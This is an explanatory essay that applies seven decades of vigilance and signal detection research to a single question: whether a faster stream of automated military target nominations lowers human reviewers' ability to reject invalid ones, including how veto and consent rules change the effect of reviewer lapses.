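# Does a faster stream of automated target nominations reduce reviewers' ability to spot bad ones?

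## Vigilance, signal detection and the review of nominated targets

In a military operation, target nomination means proposing an object, person or place for attack. Analysts long did this by hand, but software can now do part of the work and propose targets faster than people used to find them. Where nominations still need human approval before an attack, a reviewer approves or rejects each one. Some nominations are invalid because the target is civilian, friendly or misclassified by the software. The question is whether reviewers get worse at spotting the invalid ones when nominations come faster.

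Suppose a reviewer is an hour into a shift, looking at a series of images that each have a box around a vehicle. The reviewer presses "approve" or "reject", and the next image appears. Nearly all of the nominations so far have been good, and the reviewer has approved the last forty when an image of a civilian van appears.

Psychologists have studied roughly this kind of watching since the 1940s and call it vigilance. The U.S. Army's *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961) quotes the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who defined vigilance as a readiness to notice and respond to small specified changes that come at random times. Hardly anyone disputes that people who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes, but opinions differ on what this means for drone operators and targeting staff. One view is that a fast stream wears down the ability to tell good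 items from bad. Another is that this ability holds up and watchers only grow more cautious or briefly stop looking. Sceptics of both views think that laboratory vigilance tasks are a poor guide to how professionals perform at work.

### Mackworth's clock test

The research grew out of a problem on long British wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay, where aircrew watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that trained, well-motivated observers missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and Mackworth took it on, partly to find out how long a radar operator's shift should be.

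Mackworth reduced the job to a very simple task. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one equal step every second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report the skip. Some people watched for two hours without a break, some for one hour, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour's rest in between.

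Accounts of how often the pointer skipped differ slightly. Shalev gives twelve skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve per half-hour. Both could be right if the twelve skips in each half-hour all fell within 20 minutes. At one step a second, the pointer took 1,200 steps in 20 minutes and 1,800 in half an hour, so on either account at least 99% of steps required no response.

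According to the National Academies, detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the drop after 30 minutes drastic and says performance stayed low afterwards. Though worded differently, both accounts describe an early loss followed by something close to a plateau. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, reprints three curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate starts near 85% and falls to about 75%. In the other two, it starts at roughly 70% and ends slightly above 50%.

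Half-hour averages also describe the loss crudely. Teichner (1972) pooled 37 studies in *Predicting Human Performance III* and objected that averages over 10 to 30 minutes hide the period when performance changes fastest, since most of the drop comes within the first 30 minutes. With static signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. It was larger with moving displays, such as Mackworth's clock. Teichner assumed, without measuring it, that tired eyes caused the difference. If he was right, a reviewer of still images should lose less than the clock watchers did, and a reviewer of drone video might lose as much.

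Not everyone follows the average curve. The U.S. Army plan cites one experiment in which 20 to 50 percent of the group showed no decline.

Mackworth found that a half-hour break fully restored performance. *The vigilance decrement* reports that telling people how they were doing also reduced or removed the decline. Such feedback requires someone who knows the right answers, as an experimenter does, and a targeting cell may have no such person.

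The effect of encouragement is less clear. In one version of the test, the watchers also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and told them to try harder. Detections then rose sharply. Shalev treats the call as a motivating message. *The vigilance decrement* lists it as an interruption, and adds that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The call did both, so the result cannot show which one raised detections. In a further version, Mackworth warned the watchers to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a supposed danger zone. The warning had no effect, which somewhat supports the view that the interruption caused the improvement.

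### Event rate, signal rate and signal probability

"Faster" can mean several things, and much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish them. The event rate is the number of items shown per minute, including both signals and non-signals. The signal rate is the number of signals per minute or hour. The signal probability, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are signals. The signal rate equals the event rate multiplied by the signal probability, so changing one of the three always changes at least one other, though the third can stay fixed.

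Suppose a reviewer sees one nomination a minute, and six of the sixty in an hour are invalid.

| | Event rate | Signal rate (invalid nominations) | Signal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 a minute | 6 an hour | 10% |
| Twice the nominations, same number invalid | 2 a minute | 6 an hour | 5% |
| Twice the nominations, same share invalid | 2 a minute | 12 an hour | 10% |
| Same nominations, twice as many invalid | 1 a minute | 12 an hour | 20% |

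A new targeting tool could put a reviewer in any of the last three rows, or between them. If the software searches twice the area to the same standard, the share of bad nominations should stay about the same. If its users get the extra nominations by lowering the score at which it flags an object, the share probably rises. The second row applies only if every added nomination is valid.

The second row nevertheless most resembles the laboratory experiments. According to the National Academies chapter, experimenters who vary the event rate usually hold the number of signals constant, so signals make up a smaller share of events in the faster streams, although some have also equalised the probability of a signal. The laboratory rates are high compared with those in the example. Typical schedules present 5 or 30 events a minute, and Mackworth's pointer made 60 movements a minute.

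### Signal detection theory

A watcher's detection rate can fall because the watcher has become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or because the watcher sees just as well but has become less willing to report a signal. Signal detection theory is the standard way to distinguish these causes. It entered vigilance research in the early 1960s, and *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1961 symposium at which the British psychologist Donald Broadbent presented it. A participant remarked that with practice his observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones, and supposed that Broadbent would call their criteria more stringent. Broadbent said no. Stricter criteria would have reduced both correct and false detections, so observers who improve on both counts have become better at telling signals from ordinary events.

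An observer deciding whether a signal is present can have one of four outcomes: a hit (reporting a signal that is present), a false alarm (reporting a signal that is absent), a miss (not reporting a signal that is present) or a correct rejection (reporting nothing when no signal is present).

Each item gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average than non-signals, but the amount varies for both, so their bell curves of evidence overlap. The observer sets a threshold and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe two key quantities. Sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold.

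Both can be computed from the hit rate (hits as a share of signals) and the false-alarm rate (false alarms as a share of non-signals):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

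The formulas follow from placing the non-signal curve at 0, the signal curve at d' and the threshold at k. The false-alarm rate is the area of the non-signal curve above k, so its z is −k. The hit rate is the area of the signal curve above k, so its z is d' − k. Subtracting the first z from the second gives d'. Adding them and multiplying by −0.5 gives c, which equals k − d'/2, the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves. A c of zero therefore means the observer favors neither response, and a positive c means the observer wants extra evidence before reporting a signal.

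An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d' of 1 − (−1), or about 2, and a c of −0.5 × (1 − 1), or 0. Two different changes could lower the hit rate to 69%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Only c moves: the observer grows cautious | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only d' moves: the observer discriminates less well | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

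Detections fall both when observers become more cautious and when they lose sensitivity, meaning they are less able to tell signals from non-signals. Counting false alarms as well can distinguish the two, because false alarms fall with caution and rise with a loss of sensitivity. Many vigilance experiments produce hardly any false alarms, however, which is one reason researchers have long disputed whether sensitivity declines at all.

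The model is a simplification. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, lists objections that Broadbent himself raised in 1971, including that the curves may not be normal or equally wide, and that observers may be unable to arrange all their evidence along a single line. The second objection has some force here, because a reviewer may have to weigh the shape of a vehicle, where it stands and what it did in the past hour, and these may not reduce to a single "amount of evidence".

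### Approvals and rejections

Anyone applying signal detection theory to nomination review must first decide what counts as the signal. There are two options, and they give the word "cautious" opposite meanings.

| | Signal = invalid nomination | Signal = valid target |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | Rejects an invalid nomination | Approves a valid nomination |
| Miss | Approves an invalid nomination | Rejects a valid nomination |
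| False alarm | Rejects a valid nomination | Approves an invalid nomination |
| Correct rejection | Approves a valid nomination | Rejects an invalid nomination |

(The standard name of the last outcome is unlucky in this setting. With invalid nominations as the signal, a "correct rejection" is an approval.)

The same rise in c can let through more bad nominations or fewer, depending on what the reviewer is looking for. If the reviewer is looking for bad nominations and c moves from 0 to 0.5, as in the worked case, the reviewer wants more evidence before calling a nomination bad and so rejects fewer. Approvals of invalid nominations rise from 16 in 100 to 31. If the reviewer is looking for valid targets and c makes the same move, the reviewer wants more evidence before calling a target good and so approves fewer. Approvals of valid targets fall from 84 in 100 to 69, and approvals of invalid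 ones fall from 16 in 100 to 7.

A loss of sensitivity does not have this ambiguity, because exchanging the two definitions flips the sign of c but leaves d' unchanged. If d' falls from 2 to 1 with c at zero, 31 of every 100 invalid nominations get through under either definition.

Watchers in laboratory studies grow reluctant to report signals, but whether the same reluctance would lead to more bad strikes or fewer depends on which answer a reviewer thinks needs a reason. In the clock test this was obvious because watchers acted only to report a skip, whereas a reviewer with two buttons acts either way. From here on, "signal" means an invalid nomination, since reviewers are there to spot those, but whether reviewers see their task that way depends on training, instructions and screen design.

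Caution can also be entirely rational. The theory includes a formula for the best threshold, which Gawron gives in terms of how common signals are and what each outcome is worth:

optimum β = [P(non-signal) ÷ P(signal)] × [value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm] ÷ [value of a hit + cost of a miss]

Here β is how many times more likely the evidence should be under "signal" than under "non-signal" before the observer reports a signal. With bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of β equals c times d', so the formula also gives the best c. If a reviewer with a d' of 2 faces 10% invalid nominations, values all correct decisions equally and considers all errors equally bad, the best β is 90 ÷ 10, or 9, which puts c at about 1.1. That reviewer should reject only 46% of the invalid nominations. If the stream doubles and the number of invalid nominations stays the same, their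 share falls to 5%, the best β rises to 19, and the ideal rejection rate falls to 32%. This drop involves no fatigue or inattention. A reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will approve most of the bad items when nearly all the items are good.

The stakes can reverse this. If the reviewer gives invalid nominations nine times the weight of valid ones, β at 10% prevalence returns to 1 and c to 0. Whoever sets the review rules in effect chooses that weight, perhaps without putting a number on it.

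### Lapses, consent and veto

Sometimes the observer does not process an item at all, because they are looking elsewhere or thinking about something else. The psychologists Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, and *The vigilance decrement* treats it as a third explanation of missed signals, separate from a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity. In a clock test, an observer whose attention lapses does not press the button, so hits and false alarms both fall.

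Lapses can look like lower sensitivity and greater caution. If the observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms lapses on 18% of items, the rates fall to 69% and 13%. The formulas then give a d' of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.3, even though the observer's sensitivity and caution did not change on the items they looked at.

What a lapse does in nomination review depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Under a consent rule the strike waits for approval. Under a veto rule it goes ahead unless the reviewer stops it within some set time. (Writers on autonomous weapons often call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".)

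With full attention, the same reviewer would reject 84 of 100 invalid nominations and approve 16. If the reviewer lapses on 18% of them, as before, the effect depends on the rule. Under a veto rule a lapse lets the strike proceed, so about 69 strikes are stopped and 31 go ahead. Under a consent rule a lapse holds the strike back, so only about 13 go ahead. The consent rule also holds back more valid strikes. Of 100 valid nominations, about 69 are approved, down from 84 with full attention, while about 87 proceed under a veto rule. Inattention therefore leads to missed or delayed attacks on real targets under a consent rule, and to attacks on the wrong targets under a veto rule.

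A faster stream of nominations could widen the difference between veto and consent rules, even if reviewers saw and judged each target as well as before. Under a veto rule with a fixed time limit, nominations go ahead by default if time runs out while the reviewer is busy with an earlier one, whereas under a consent rule they wait in a queue.

All this assumes that an inattentive reviewer presses nothing. But a reviewer who has approved forty nominations in a row may press "approve" on the forty-first without taking it in. That is also a lapse, because the answer did not depend on the image. If every lapse took this form, the consent rule would give the same figures as the veto rule, and 31 of the 100 invalid nominations would go ahead, each with a recorded human approval.

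## The case that fast streams reduce discrimination over time

A reviewer who has judged two hundred nominations in quick succession may have become worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones, such as a missile launcher from a civilian van. On this view, d', the measure of this ability in signal detection theory, falls during the shift, and it falls further when the stream is faster. The reviewer still looks at every image and is no more reluctant to reject than at the start. Telling such a reviewer to reject more readily would therefore catch more invalid nominations, but it would also cause more valid ones to be rejected.

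### The first experiments on event rate

*Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes a 1964 experiment in which Jerison and Pickett had people watch a bar of light for 80 minutes. The bar jumped twice in each event, and an event was a signal if the second jump was 35 millimetres instead of 29. Watchers detected about 90% of the signals at 5 events a minute and about 30% in a faster stream. Performance declined during the session only in the faster stream. Reece gives the faster rate as 15 events a minute, but the signal probability she reports for it, 0.0062, fits 30 a minute (15 signals among 2,400 events).

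Both groups saw 15 signals in the 80 minutes, or about 11 an hour. Signals therefore made up 3.75% of the slow stream and only 0.6% of the fast one, and Reece objects that their rarity, not the speed, may have lowered detections. The formula for the best threshold gives a rough estimate of how much rarity alone could lower them. An observer with a d' of 4 who always set the best threshold and considered all errors equally bad would detect about 88% of the signals in the slow stream and 77% in the fast one. Detections actually fell much further, to 30%. But real watchers may overreact to rarity, and the detection rate alone is not enough to tell whether these watchers did.

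Jane Mackworth also measured sensitivity, in a 1965 experiment where the signals were occasional brighter flashes among ordinary ones. *The vigilance decrement* reports that d' fell over the watch when the ordinary flashes came fast and held steady when they came more slowly. Reece objects to this experiment too, because it varied several things at once.

Mackworth had other evidence that discrimination can fade. In 1963, she and a colleague, Taylor, had tested people on a clock whose hand moved steadily and sometimes paused for a moment. Their observers' d' fell as the session went on, even in a forced-choice version of the test. Forced choice requires an answer every time, so reluctance to report a signal cannot lower the score, although a lapse still could, since an observer who was not looking would have to guess. When Mackworth later compared this clock with the jumping clock of Norman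 Mackworth's original test, d' fell only on the steady one. The missed skips in that original test, which began the field, may therefore have had little to do with discrimination.

### More events and more signals

A higher event rate usually lowers detection, but a higher signal rate usually raises it. According to the National Academies chapter, watchers detect a larger share of signals, and respond to them sooner, when more signals occur in a given period. If a targeting tool produced more bad nominations per hour, each one could therefore be easier to catch, though more might still get through in total.

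But people can detect more signals without getting better at telling them from non-signals. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. They varied the share of such rows from 2% to 36%. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that both hits and false alarms rose with that share, which suggests that people had become more willing to say "signal". Detection can also decline over time even when signals are frequent. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, a conference poster, describes 56 people who watched for images that stayed on screen slightly too long. These made up 10, 15 or 20% of the images, far more than in most vigilance studies, but detections still fell clearly as the task went on.

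An experimenter has to vary both rates to separate them. Loeb and Binford (1968) varied both in *Variation in performance on auditory and visual monitoring tasks*, using seven groups of 16 students. Each student did an hour of watching and an hour of listening on different days. The table gives the share of events that were signals in each group.

| | 6 events a minute | 12 events a minute | 24 events a minute |
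|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 signals a minute | 1 in 12 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 48 |
| 1 signal a minute | 1 in 6 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 24 |
| 2 signals a minute | not tested | 1 in 6 | not tested |

In the visual task a spot of light moved round a circle, much like Mackworth's pointer, and the signal was a double jump. In the auditory task the signal was a slightly louder burst of noise. Detections fell in both tasks as the event rate rose. The signal rate reliably affected only the auditory task, and Loeb and Binford concluded that the event rate mattered more.

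The National Academies chapter cites this experiment as evidence that a faster rate does harm even when signals make up the same share of events. The results only partly support this. When Loeb and Binford compared groups with equal shares, listeners detected more signals at the slower rate in two of the three comparisons, but watchers showed no such difference. However, watchers' d' did look lower at the faster rate when signals were 1 in 24 events.

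A fast stream could lower d' from the first minute, or it could make d' fall more steeply as the watch goes on. Loeb and Binford found that visual d' was generally lowest at 24 events a minute and declined over the hour, but they report no sign of a steeper decline at that rate. Reece reads a 1968 experiment by Taub and Osborne as showing the same pattern, with more events leading to fewer detections throughout but no change in the rate of decline. If nominations followed that pattern, shorter shifts would do little to reduce the harm from a fast stream, and only slowing it would help.

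### Parasuraman's experiments

Raja Parasuraman's 1979 experiments are the best evidence for a steeper decline. *The vigilance decrement* describes the first, in which people listened to sounds at either 15 or 30 a minute. Signals came about once a minute in the slow stream and twice a minute in the fast one, so they made up about 7% of the sounds in both. Keeping that share constant removed the confound in Jerison and Pickett's design. The change from the slow stream to the fast one also resembles a targeting tool doubling its output without changing the share of bad nominations.

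Parasuraman also varied the type of judgment. In a simultaneous discrimination, each item contains everything the observer needs to judge it. His listeners heard bursts of noise, some of which contained a tone. In a successive discrimination, the observer has to compare each item with a remembered standard. In this task every sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one, which listeners could recognise only by remembering how loud the others were.

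After practice, each participant worked through three 15-minute blocks and rated every sound on a four-step confidence scale. With these ratings, Parasuraman could estimate d' at several thresholds instead of a single yes-or-no threshold.

| | 15 sounds a minute | 30 sounds a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous (tone hidden in noise) | d' held steady | d' held steady |
| Successive (slightly louder tone) | d' held steady | d' fell |

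Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, so listeners probably grew more cautious in all of them. Greater caution is compatible with an additional loss of discrimination when the stream is fast and listeners have to remember the standard. Scarcer signals cannot explain that loss, because the fast group heard twice as many signals per minute, which should have helped if anything.

The remaining alternative was that the simultaneous task avoided the loss because it involved picking a sound out of noise, not because it demanded less of memory. Parasuraman tested this in a second experiment with a pair of flashing lights. In the successive version, both lights dimmed slightly in a signal, so the observer had to remember their usual brightness. In one simultaneous version, only one light dimmed, and the observer could compare it with the other. In another, a small circle appeared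 inside one of the lights. Hits declined in all three versions, but d' fell only when both lights dimmed.

### The line at 24 events a minute

These experiments tested a rule that Parasuraman and Davies had drawn in 1977 from published studies. They sorted the studies by sense (sight or hearing), number of sources monitored, type of discrimination and event rate. Sensitivity declined only in studies that combined a fast event rate with successive discrimination, though not in all of them. The sense involved and the number of sources seemed not to matter.

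Upadhyay and Singh (2013), in *Effect of Task Demand and Intrinsic Motivation on Human Vigilance Task Performance*, count 24 or more events a minute as a high rate. That is at least one event every 2.5 seconds, a pace that may or may not occur in military review. The cutoff came from sorting existing studies into two groups, not from observing where discrimination begins to fail. Parasuraman's own comparison of 15 with 30 events a minute is consistent with a threshold anywhere between those rates, or with a gradual worsening and no threshold.

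Baddeley and Colquhoun's disks fit the rule. They appeared 30 times a minute, but the observer could compare each disk with its neighbours, and d' did not fall over time. A 1969 experiment by Stroh does not fit. According to Reece, it tested brightness discrimination at 6, 20 and 60 events a minute, and d' was higher at the faster rates. Under the rule, a task that relies on memory should have lower d' at faster rates, yet Stroh thought d' was higher because the task relied on memory. His explanation is plausible, since at 60 events a minute the last flash is only a second old and an observer may still remember it well.

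When sensitivity did fall, the loss was usually moderate. John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments of the 1970s and put the significant losses of d' at around 20%. If a reviewer with no bias toward approving or rejecting fell from a d' of 2 to 1.6, they would approve 21 of every 100 invalid nominations instead of 16, and reject valid ones at the same rates.

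### The meta-analysis of 1995

A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) extended the case well beyond fast successive tasks. It covered 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992 and calculated how far sensitivity fell in each of their 138 experimental conditions. *The vigilance decrement* gives the mean effect size as 0.73 and the median as 0.55, with one outlier near 5. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. See and colleagues concluded that watchers lose discrimination in many kinds of task, including ones considered safe under the older rule.

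See and colleagues calculated the effect size for each condition by subtracting sensitivity in the last period from sensitivity in the first, then dividing by the square root of the mean square error for the time effect. The divisor is roughly the unexplained scatter in people's scores from one period to the next. If that scatter were 0.3 units of d', an effect of 0.73 would mean a fall in d' of about 0.2, not 0.73. Because the divisor leaves out lasting differences between people, the result is usually larger than an effect size based on the full spread of individual scores.

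See and colleagues added to the 1977 rule a distinction between sensory and cognitive tasks. In a sensory task the signal is a physical change, such as a brighter flash. In a cognitive task the items are symbols, as in an experiment by Nuechterlein and colleagues (1983) in which people watched blurred digits for a zero. See and colleagues used a regression covering event rates from 5 to 60 a minute, and found that the effect of event rate on the loss of discrimination over time depended on both the discrimination type and the stimulus type.

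| Discrimination | Stimulus | Predicted loss of sensitivity as events get faster |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | Sensory | Grows from near 0 to about 1.0 |
| Simultaneous | Cognitive | Grows from near 0 to about 0.5 |
| Simultaneous | Sensory | Shrinks slightly |
| Successive | Cognitive | Shrinks slightly |

The meta-analysis suggests that lost sensitivity is common but that the effect of speed is conditional. For half the classes, a faster stream does not worsen the trend over time. The regression also compares conditions from different studies, and the fast tasks may have differed from the slow ones in ways that the three factors do not capture. The 138 conditions come from only 42 studies, so many share a laboratory and a procedure. Parasuraman's comparison is smaller, but it varied the rate within one experiment.

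Some critics dispute the measurements behind this case. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attribute the decline to caution. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* cites work suggesting that changes in willingness to respond can be mistaken for lost sensitivity.

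### Nomination review under this scheme

Reviewing a nomination could belong to any of the four classes, depending on what the reviewer has to check and what is on the screen.

| Review task | Class | Effect of a faster stream on the loss of d' over a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the boxed vehicle with a reference photograph beside it | Simultaneous, sensory | Slightly smaller loss |
| Judge from memory whether the vehicle has the outline of a launcher | Successive, sensory | Much larger loss |
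| Notice that a courtyard is busier than in earlier video | Successive, sensory | Much larger loss |
| Check coordinates against a list of protected sites on the same screen | Simultaneous, cognitive | Larger loss |
| Check a written summary against memorised rules on who may be attacked | Successive, cognitive | Slightly smaller loss |

Under this scheme, adding a reference photograph to the display would stop speed from harming reviewers' performance. Replacing the photograph with a block of text to check against another would make speed harmful again. A reviewer who does all five checks on every nomination would be doing tasks from all four classes at once, and the scheme does not predict how speed would affect that combination.

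Even the single tasks are hard to classify. Telling a launcher from a van requires knowing what launchers look like and what they are for, so it differs from noticing a dimmer light. Counting it as cognitive would move it from the class in which speed does most harm to one in which speed slightly helps. The regression doesn't show which class is right, because photographs of vehicles fit neither its cognitive tasks, which used letters, digits and other symbols, nor its sensory tasks, which used simple physical differences.

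### Later experiments that varied the rate

Several laboratory studies roughly test the scheme. Upadhyay and Singh asked 43 students to watch squares for 40 minutes and respond whenever one measured 3.5 centimetres instead of 3.3. This is a successive sensory task, the kind in which speed should do the most harm. Squares appeared 15 or 60 times a minute, and 20% were targets at both rates. Students did better at the slower rate, as the scheme predicts. But the score counted only correct detections, so part of the difference may be because students responded more cautiously at the faster rate.

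*Missed signals and the vigilance decrement* (1987), a thesis from Texas Tech University, used a successive task with words presented at 15 or 30 a minute. At the fast rate, detections fell substantially over time while response times stayed constant. At the slow rate, people kept detecting most signals but responded more and more slowly. The fast-rate result fits poorly with the regression, in which speed slightly reduces the loss in successive cognitive tasks. But false alarms fell too, so some of the drop in detections may reflect caution.

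The slow group may have been taking more time to stay accurate. A watcher who is becoming less efficient can still answer correctly by taking longer, as long as the next item does not arrive first. A reviewer with a queue and no deadline might do the same, in which case the first sign of trouble would be a longer queue rather than more bad approvals.

The thesis also included a memory test afterwards, in which people did better than chance at recognising signals they had detected, but not signals they had missed. If they had seen the missed signals clearly and chosen not to report them, they would probably have remembered some of them. The result fits a failure to take the signals in, either because processing had weakened or because the person was not paying attention at all.

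Another Texas Tech thesis, *The effect of event rate on sustained attention and stress states* (2002), varied the rate in a simultaneous sensory task, for which the regression predicts that speed helps slightly. It concluded that observers became overloaded as events came faster and found no sign that slow streams left them underloaded. These experiments support the general claim that speed makes watching harder, but they are weaker evidence that See and colleagues identified the right exceptions.

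The difficulty of each judgment also seems to matter. Reece measured how well people could tell two stimuli apart before and after a watch. People working at a difficulty where they judged 90% correctly showed no decline. Those at 75% declined sharply, and those at 60% declined less. If this carried over to targeting, reviewers would stay reliable at spotting obvious errors, such as a box drawn round a school bus, but get worse at spotting less obvious ones.

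### Why speed might harm discrimination

Laboratory items usually vanish quickly; each light in Loeb and Binford's visual task lasted a quarter of a second. A nomination may stay on the screen until the reviewer answers, which may take minutes. In a 1971 review of the field, Donald Broadbent expected no decline in detections when signals remain in view. The laboratory losses may or may not extend to slow, deliberate review, depending on what causes them. Researchers have proposed three main causes.

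**Habituation** is the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring, as when a person stops hearing a fan. Jane Mackworth applied the idea to vigilance in the late 1960s. Each ordinary event slightly weakens the brain's response to the next, and a shorter gap leaves less time for recovery. The response to signals weakens too, because they closely resemble the ordinary events. The theory predicts almost no loss of discrimination for a reviewer who sees a different scene every few minutes, and more for one who flicks through hundreds of near-identical grey overhead images of vehicles.

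There is little direct evidence. In 1970 Jerison plotted detections late in an 80-minute watch against the gap between events, alongside measurements of the brain's response to sounds at various gaps. Both rose as the gaps grew longer. But the detections came from his own visual experiments and the brain responses from another laboratory's work on hearing, so the similar curves don't establish a link. Parasuraman's experiment with flashing lights is a bigger problem. Observers saw much the same repeated flashes in the successive and simultaneous versions but lost sensitivity only in the successive one, whereas repetition alone should have reduced it in both.

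Jerison and Pickett favoured a different account, in which watchers grow reluctant to keep looking. Looking at each event takes effort, and a look that finds no signal goes unrewarded. When a fast stream contains few signals, many looks go unrewarded, so the watcher starts to look carelessly or not at all. In 1965, Jerison, Pickett and Stenson distinguished careless or "blurred" observing, which lowers sensitivity, from distraction, which causes lapses.

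On this account, the share of bad nominations matters more than the pace when review is slow. If one nomination in twenty is bad, a careful inspection can find a problem only one time in twenty, whether nominations arrive every minute or every ten. A reviewer with a single image on the screen can hardly avoid seeing it, but can stop zooming in, stop opening the supporting file and approve on a glance. Effort also matters, and inspecting a nomination properly takes far more of it than glancing at a light. Slow review therefore offers no general protection on this account.

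The main objection to this account comes from auditory tasks, where the problem should largely disappear because a listener wearing headphones cannot look away. Loeb and Binford found that visual d' fell over the hour while auditory d' did not, which supports the account. But Parasuraman found a fall in auditory d' in his fast successive condition. Loeb and Binford also pointed out that frequent signals should reward looking and so help the visual task most, but in their data the signal rate affected the auditory task more. Defenders can reply that listeners' minds wander too, but this changes the claim from where people look to what they attend to, which is much harder to test.

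The most widely held explanation is **resource theory**. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) describe it as the view that continuous watching uses up mental resources shared with working memory faster than they recover. A fast stream uses more of these resources per minute and leaves shorter gaps for recovery, and having to remember a standard adds to the load. This would explain why speed and memory did harm together in Parasuraman's experiments. It also fits a finding in the National Academies chapter that people do worse when events arrive at irregular times, especially in successive tasks. Irregular timing forces them to keep watching, without the brief rests between events that regular timing allows.

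Helton and Russell tested resource theory by interrupting people as they worked. In their first experiment, 266 students watched for ovals that appeared slightly too far from the centre of a screen, with one oval every 1.2 seconds. After about two minutes, some rested and some switched to spotting letters, in both cases for less than two minutes, while the others carried on. Sensitivity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.915 to 0.931 after rest. It fell from 0.908 to 0.883 with continuous work and by almost as much, from 0.910 to 0.886, after the letter task. Resource theory predicts partial recovery after a partly different task, but only response times showed this. They slowed by 18 milliseconds after rest, 33 after the letter task and 70 after continuous work.

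People's ratings of how hard the work felt also support this case. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) had 64 students act as factory inspectors for 50 minutes, with 20 parts a minute and 5% of them damaged. Half pressed a key to reject bad parts. The others pressed it to accept good ones, much as a reviewer approves nominations. Both groups missed more bad parts as time passed, and both rated the work as far more demanding than sorting cards. The decline was milder among those who pressed to accept, but they also wrongly rejected about 16% of good parts, against 3% in the other group. For them, doing nothing counted as a rejection, so a lapse could catch a bad part by accident.

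Critics of resource theory usually object that its supporters have often failed to specify what the resource is. Without an independent measure of the resource, the explanation is circular, because the decline in performance it is meant to explain is also the evidence that resources have run low. Helton and Russell accept that this vagueness has drawn much of the criticism, and they tried to do better with their interruption experiments. Ratings of effort don't provide an independent measure, because staying focused on something dull can also feel like hard work.

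The theory gives no single answer for slow, deliberate review, because reviewers tire from mental work per minute, not nominations per minute. Someone who gets a nomination every ten minutes, settles it in two and rests for eight should lose little of their ability to spot bad ones. Someone who spends the full ten minutes comparing video, maps and reports from memory might tire as badly as a person watching flashes, even though that rate would be extremely slow for any vigilance study. Practice could reduce the load. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which performance stayed stable once several hundred trials had made the judgment automatic. But a judgment can only become automatic if the same features always call for the same answer, and whether a van is a lawful target may depend on who is inside it.

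## The case that observers become more cautious or lapse

A reviewer who approves more bad nominations late in a shift may still be able to tell good from bad as well as before. On this view, the reviewer now requires more evidence before rejecting a nomination, or lets some through without paying attention to them. A faster stream could therefore change how many bad nominations get through without impairing the reviewer's judgment.

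### The conflict of the 1960s

In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory tested how noise and time on watch affected people watching or listening for signals. They concluded that people became stricter about what they would report, while d' held steady. In the same year, Mackworth and Taylor published the clock experiments in which d' fell. *The vigilance decrement* notes that detections did not fall in Broadbent and Gregory's study, so there was no decrement for the stricter criterion to explain.

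Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a flash every 3.5 seconds. The signal was a slightly brighter flash, and after each flash the observer answered yes or no and said whether they were sure. Again, d' did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory guessed that it falls only in tasks that strain the senses. *The vigilance decrement* calls this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found that d' fell in both easy and hard versions of their clock task, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were of middling difficulty.

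How often observers responded doesn't explain the conflict either. Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every 5 seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 observers responded about once a minute or less. But the 1965 observers responded more often than Mackworth and Taylor's, and their d' still didn't fall.

Most later studies supported Broadbent and Gregory. A 1970 review by Swets and Kristofferson listed more than ten in which d' did not fall. The contrary evidence came mainly from Mackworth and Taylor's experiment and five others that Mackworth or Taylor ran with the same clock. In 1977, Swets reviewed about 30 newer applications of the theory, half of them in industry. He concluded that watchers consistently adopt a stricter criterion as time passes, and that this almost always explains part of the fall in detections and often explains all of it. He considered a loss of sensitivity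 "not very likely" with typical displays.

Broadbent suggested a compromise in 1971. For signals that vanish quickly, he expected sensitivity (d') to fall when events come fast, but expected observers only to become more cautious when events come slowly. If he was right, a reviewer who gets one nomination every few minutes is more likely to become reluctant to reject nominations than to lose the ability to tell good ones from bad.

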